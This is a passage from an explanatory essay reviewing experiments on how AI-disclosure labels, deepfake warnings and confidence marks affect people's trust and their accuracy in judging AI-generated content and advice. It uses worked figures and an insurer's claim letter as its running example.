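With the label that reduces acceptance of both right and wrong answers, people catch four errors instead of two, but they also reject eight more right answers.

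More generally, let *p* be the share of the AI's answers that are right and *d* the drop in the acceptance rate, the same for right and wrong answers. Rejecting more right answers lowers accuracy by *dp*, and rejecting more wrong ones raises it by *d*(1 − *p*), so accuracy changes by *d*(1 − 2*p*). In this example, the change is 0.1 × (1 − 1.6) = −0.06, or six fewer correct decisions in every 100. A uniform drop in trust improves accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than half the time. People would do better to trust this AI more, since accepting all its answers would give them 80 correct decisions in every 100.

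The formula treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. If accepting a wrong answer is *k* times as harmful as rejecting a right one, a uniform drop in reliance does more good than harm when *k* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*). This threshold is 4 for an AI that is right 80% of the time, and 19 for one that is right 95% of the time. For a claimant who could lose thousands by accepting a wrong letter but only ten minutes by contesting a right one, *k* is well above both thresholds. For a patient, ignoring good advice may be as dangerous as following bad advice, in which case *k* is 1 and the drop does more harm than good with either AI.

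Psychologists measure a person's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones separately from their general trust. The measure of this ability, called sensitivity, is *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), where *H* is the share of right answers the person accepts, *F* is the share of wrong answers they accept, and *z* converts a share into standard deviations. Sensitivity is zero in the first two rows of the table and about 1.3 in the third.

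### Reading "AI" as "false"

*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) measured sensitivity among 1,354 people in the United States and the EU. Each participant judged whether the claims in 24 social media posts were true. Half the posts had AI-generated images and half had human-made ones, and half of each kind made a true claim. One group saw no labels, another saw a label on every AI image, and a third saw labels that were sometimes wrong.

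The researchers thought labels might make people consider every claim more carefully. Instead, people seem to have treated the label as a sign that the claim was false:

| Post | Correct judgments when labels were in use |
|---|---|
| False claim, AI image | More |
| True claim, AI image | Fewer |
| False claim, human-made image | Fewer |
| True claim, human-made image | No clear change |

People correctly rejected false claims with AI images slightly more often when the images had labels (84.9%) than when they didn't (82.1%). But average sensitivity fell from 0.47 without labels to 0.41 with them. For someone with no leaning towards either answer, that means judging roughly 58% of posts correctly instead of 59%. The fall only just reached statistical significance, so the safest reading is that labels didn't help.

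The experiment's design also put people who used the label as a shortcut at a disadvantage, because exactly half the posts with AI images were true. The researchers couldn't find enough true posts with realistic AI images, so they rewrote the captions of false ones. On a site where most AI images illustrate false claims, a reader who distrusted every labeled post would often be right. That habit would mislead them on a site where businesses use AI to illustrate ordinary announcements.

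### Science posts in China

In *Visible sources and invisible risks* (2026), Lin and Zhang asked 433 people in China to rate eight posts about food safety and disease prevention, all written by GPT-4 in the style of the social network Weibo. Four posts were accurate, and four were based on rumours that a Chinese fact-checking platform had debunked. Each post appeared at random with or without a red notice reading, "Attention: The content was detected as being generated by AI".

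The notice lowered the credibility of true posts by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale and raised that of false posts, the reverse of what Lin and Zhang had expected. People with more negative attitudes to AI marked down the true posts more heavily. Among these people, false posts about food safety still gained credibility, but less of it.

Lin and Zhang suggest that readers see AI as objective, which helps a false claim that sounds factual, but also as lacking human expertise, which hurts a careful explanation. They add that optimism about technology in China may explain why Western studies haven't found the same pattern. They did not test either idea.

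A simpler possibility is that the notice just made readers less sure of themselves. Lin and Zhang chose true posts that had scored above 3.5 in a pilot test and false posts that had scored between 1.5 and 2.5, so less confident readers would have moved both sets of ratings towards the middle of the scale. Either way, readers separated true posts from false ones less well. With only eight posts, we can't tell how widely the result applies, but it is a good reason to test every label on both true and false material, because a study that used only one kind would have missed half the effect.

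### What happens to the items without a label

In the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, people believed more of the false claims with human-made photographs when other posts had AI labels. They may have assumed that the platform had labelled everything suspicious. Psychologists call this the *implied truth effect* and first found it with fact-checkers' warnings. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* reports that the effect persists even when researchers explain the labelling policy to participants. A footnote saying "we do not check every post" may therefore not prevent it.

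Altay and Gilardi looked for the same effect with AI labels on news headlines and didn't find it. Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest that pictures and text may work differently. Their other explanation is that labels direct people's limited attention towards AI and away from older tricks, such as a real photograph with a false caption.

Even a small effect on unlabelled posts could matter, because most posts have no label. A site might have 1,000 false posts, 100 of them with labelled AI images. If the label makes people 2.8 percentage points less likely to believe those 100, a rise of about 0.3 points in belief in the other 900 would cancel the benefit. An experiment of this size could not reliably detect a rise that small.

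Missing labels make this worse, and many marks disappear before a picture reaches its viewers. In the group that saw some wrong labels, a third of the AI images had no label, and people were more likely to believe the false claims shown with those images. They kept using the labels even though 72% of the group said they had noticed unlabeled AI images. But 67% of the group with perfect labels said the same, so this suspicion was weak evidence that labels were missing.

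### Notices that prompt a check

A label can also help indirectly, by prompting people to check an item. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, the January 2026 news study, measured checking as well as trust. After each article, readers could use a token to see where the story came from. They believed tokens were limited, although they weren't. For every 100 articles, readers used about 31 tokens with no disclosure, 42 with a one-line disclosure about AI, and 46 with a detailed one.

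One-line disclosures barely changed trust. Detailed notes lowered it for lifestyle stories, from 9.9 to 9.2 out of 15, but not for political ones. A publisher could therefore use one line to get readers to do most of the extra checking without the loss of trust.

The evidence for this is weak. The study began with 40 people and dropped six who missed the disclosure in at least one session, so the results cover only readers who noticed it every time. Everyone read the articles without disclosures first, and some may have spent more tokens later because they were used to the system by then. In interviews, 22 of the 34 remaining participants said they checked a source because the topic interested them, and 19 mentioned trust.

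The study didn't measure whether checking helped anyone find an error. A token revealed only the original publisher's logo and headline, which would expose an invented source but not a misquoted figure. Still, checking is more promising than general suspicion, because what a reader finds depends on whether the article is right. The claimant's letter could similarly say, "We drafted this letter with AI. The exclusion is in section 4.2 of your policy," and the claimant could read that clause in two minutes.

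### How much weight people give to advice

Experiments on advice look at what people do with it. In a common design, someone makes an estimate, sees an adviser's figure and then revises the estimate. The *weight of advice* is the distance they moved divided by the distance to the advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A claimant guesses that the ceiling will cost €1,000 to repair, hears €2,000 from an adviser and settles on €1,400. The claimant has given the advice a weight of 0.4, on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it completely).

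*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports a forecasting experiment in which participants gave an average weight of 0.41 to advice from a personal AI and 0.44 to advice from a human expert. We can't tell from these weights whether participants were right to treat the two so similarly, because a high weight is sensible only when the adviser knows more than the person asking.

AI is sometimes more accurate than human experts. *Trusting the AI rather than the expert?* (Wunderlich, Reis and colleagues, 2026) mentions a test in which an AI tool correctly predicted 75% of American football results, compared with 63% for a team of eight sportscasters. A fan betting on those games would have lost money by giving the AI's forecasts less weight because of their label. The same paper describes a theory that people prefer an algorithm's advice only if they think it is more capable than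 a human and they don't want personal treatment. A claimant may well want personal treatment, and could discount a correct letter for that reason.

Labels can also change how people judge the same advice. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), people rated AI-written advice about half a standard deviation higher in quality when it had an "Expert" label than when it had none. In a blind test reported in *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, psychologists and psychotherapists preferred AI advice to expert advice but couldn't tell which was which. About 94% preferred the advice they believed an expert had written. Some may have guessed "expert" because they liked the advice, so the blind test is weaker evidence about labels than the financial study, which varied the label itself.

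### Doctors and patients

Doctors should be better than most people at judging an AI's advice, because they can examine the evidence themselves. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave 265 doctors eight chest X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis. Human experts had prepared all the advice and deliberately made it wrong in two cases. Half the doctors read that the advice came from an AI, and the other half read that it came from an experienced radiologist.

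The radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from an AI. But the label had no statistically significant effect on how often they or the other physicians reached the right diagnosis. Wrong advice misled many of them whichever label it carried. About 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the physicians from internal and emergency medicine misdiagnosed both of the cases that came with wrong advice. The radiologists' lower ratings of AI advice therefore did not show that they were guarding against its errors.

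A later experiment with the same materials, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, found that physicians made more accurate diagnoses when the advice had an AI label. But all the advice was correct, so anything that made physicians follow it more often would have improved their accuracy. The result therefore can't show that the label helped them judge the advice.

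Van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025) also measured speed in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*. In their first experiment, 46 people without medical training judged whether X-rays showed a broken bone, with advice that was right about 65% of the time. They took 90 milliseconds longer when the advice was labelled as coming from an "AI" than when it was labelled as coming from "other participants". The extra caution made no detectable difference to what they accepted. Under either label, they accepted 82% of the correct advice and 26% of the wrong advice.

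Those figures imply that people decided correctly about 79% of the time, well above the accuracy of the advice. They could do this because they could see the X-ray themselves and the researchers had chosen fractures that were easy to see. The claimant is in a similar position if the letter quotes the exclusion clause in full, but in a much worse one if it states only the conclusion.

People can know that AI is involved and still miss its mistakes, even when the evidence is plain. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) told physicians that an AI had sorted 60 fictional patients by how well they would respond to a drug. The sorting was meaningless, because 70% of treated patients recovered in both groups, compared with 20% of untreated ones. The 105 physicians included in the analysis saw the outcome after every decision. They still gave the drug to 89% of the patients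 in the "highly sensitive" group and 56% of the others, and at the end judged it more effective in the first group.

The physicians treated fewer of the "lowly sensitive" patients and so saw fewer of them recover, which seemed to confirm the AI's sorting. Every physician knew about the AI, so the experiment can't show whether hiding it would have made things better or worse. It does show that experts can rely on a useless system even when its involvement is fully disclosed.

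Patients also respond to disclosure, but often by changing which providers they are willing to see. *Effectiveness of Humanized AI Avatars and Messenger Gender for Dental Postprocedure Instructions* reports experiments in which telling people that AI had generated a video about dental aftercare did not significantly affect whether they planned to follow the instructions. However, these people were less willing to return to the dentist than those who had watched a real person.

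*Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* reports that 1,276 adults were less willing to make an appointment with a doctor if they read that the doctor used AI for any purpose, including administration. A patient who avoids a doctor after reading that the clinic uses AI for paperwork has learned nothing about the quality of the diagnosis.

### Warnings that people believe

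*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) tested whether people act on warnings that a video is fake. Such a warning should be the easiest disclosure to act on, since a fabricated confession is no evidence of a crime. In two experiments, a fictional official appeared to admit taking a bribe, and in a third, a fictional vegan influencer appeared to admit eating meat. Before watching, some participants read either a generic warning that deepfakes exist or a specific warning that the video was one.

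The table shows the share of participants in the second and third experiments who thought the person was guilty and cited the video as a reason. Each group had 34 to 60 participants.

| Video | No warning | Generic warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official, deepfake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Official, real recording of an actor | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| Influencer, deepfake | 87.5% | Not tested | 56.0% |
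| Influencer, real recording of an actor | 83.3% | Not tested | 78.9% |

The specific warning helped, but about half the people who saw it before a deepfake still relied on the video, including many who believed the warning. In the first experiment, 52 people saw the warning and agreed that the video was fake, and 28 of them still used it to conclude that the official was guilty.

The official was invented for the experiment, so some viewers may have treated the fake confession as part of his story and judged whether he was guilty within it. People judge film villains the same way, even though they know the film is fiction. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

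The generic warning did not detectably change whether people thought the video was fake, but it lowered their ratings of the official's guilt whether the recording was real or not. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against generic warnings because these warnings encourage cynicism about all video. A specific warning on a genuine video also does damage (second row), and an offender could exploit this by claiming that a genuine recording is a deepfake.

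Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) tested a stronger warning in a larger follow-up, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*. They asked 1,250 people in Britain about a fictional hit-and-run. Some watched a deepfake video of a witness accusing a politician, with or without a warning that the video was probably a deepfake and its content therefore likely false. Others only read a report of the crash. The warning made people less inclined to blame the politician, but they still blamed him more than people who had never seen the video. Removing a damaging deepfake is therefore safer than labelling it.

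### What could go on the label instead

The word "AI" covers both good and bad systems. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), people rated the trustworthiness of AI answers to medical questions at an average of 4.26 when the answers were highly accurate and 4.06 when they were inaccurate, so readers couldn't rely on the writing to spot inaccurate answers. Doctors' answers averaged 3.85, not significantly different from the inaccurate AI answers.

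An error rate would help people distinguish one system from another. In the experiment with good and bad AI systems described earlier, people chose better when they could see accuracy scores, at least when most of the systems were good. But an overall rate is the same for every answer a system gives. Knowing that a system is right 80% of the time can help people decide whether to prefer it to their own guess, but not which of its answers to reject.

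For that, the label has to vary from answer to answer. Suppose the AI marks 30 of its 100 answers as uncertain, and 17 of those 30 are wrong. Only 3 of the other 70 are. The results depend on what people do with the marks:

| What people do | Correct decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Accept every answer | 80 |
| Reject the 30 marked answers and accept the rest | 84 |
| Check the 30 marked answers successfully and accept the rest | 97 |
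| Reject 30 answers marked at random and accept the rest | 62 |

Rejecting every marked answer is barely better than accepting all the answers, because 13 of the marked ones are right. Nearly all the benefit comes from knowing which answers to check. The last row is a warning to vendors, since a mark that doesn't track real errors is worse than none. Gaube and colleagues recommend developing tools that show their confidence clearly. In their study, physicians were less confident in their wrong diagnoses, so a well-placed low-confidence mark might have persuaded some to look again.

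A general reminder that AI makes mistakes is much weaker. Spearing and colleagues describe an earlier study in which such a reminder alone didn't reduce the influence of a misleading AI-written article. People who saw both the reminder and a later correction were no longer influenced by the article. A company that finds an error in its letters should therefore write to the people who received them, even if the letters already had a disclaimer.

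A label could also describe human checking, but its wording can change how people react. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) compared reactions to arguments with different stated authors. People trusted an argument more when told that a human had written it with AI help than when told that AI had written it. Saying that AI had written it with human help did not clearly increase trust compared with naming AI alone, and only 67% of the people who saw that description later identified it correctly. A company could gain trust by describing the human as the main author without checking the output any more carefully.

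A line such as "An employee has compared this letter with your policy" is harder to misread. It helps the claimant judge the letter if letters with that line are right more often than letters without it. The insurer can check this by auditing a sample of each. Lin and Zhang propose adding a second line to an AI label, saying that nobody has independently verified the information. That seems sensible for posts that nobody has checked, but they haven't tested it, and if the line appeared on every post, it would soon become another uniform warning.

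More detailed labels don't always help. In *See, trust, and interact*, Chen, Lai and colleagues studied 60 Chinese high school students and found that a simple label raised trust in AI chatbots but lowered trust in news. A detailed label greatly reduced the sharing of news. In the January 2026 news study, 15 people suggested a short notice with more information a click away. This would suit a claimant who wants the clause number first and may never want the model's name.

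### Products with several suppliers

None of these experiments tested a product like the insurer's, in which one company's model might summarise the claim, another's write the letter and an employee approve it. The closest evidence is about doctors who use AI. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* notes that earlier experiments had mixed results. In some, people accepted a joint decision by a doctor and an AI as readily as one by a doctor alone, while in others they thought less of the doctor once they knew about the AI.

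Even there, the doctor and the patient know that the AI exists. *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* examines how details such as regulatory approval or a hospital's certification affect patients' choices, but its results depend on patients having all this information. In a long supply chain, even the company talking to the customer may not have it.

An insurer could gather some of the missing evidence using its own old letters. It could select 100, some containing known errors, and record whether each error came from the summary, the draft or the employee's changes. Volunteers would see the letters with no label, with a label saying only that AI was involved, or with a note explaining which steps a person had checked, and would choose which letters to contest. The insurer would have to count both the errors they caught and the correct letters they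 contested, because counting only the errors would favor the most alarming label.

The name of the model could also matter because a claimant might ask a personal AI to check the insurer's letter. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, people who saw forecasts from both a business's AI and a personal AI put only about a third of the weight on their own first estimate. If each system misjudges 20% of letters and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong about 4% of the time. If they run on the same model and make the same mistakes, both will be wrong 20% of the time, and their agreement will reassure the claimant for no good reason. The claimant would need to know which model drafted the letter to tell which situation applies.
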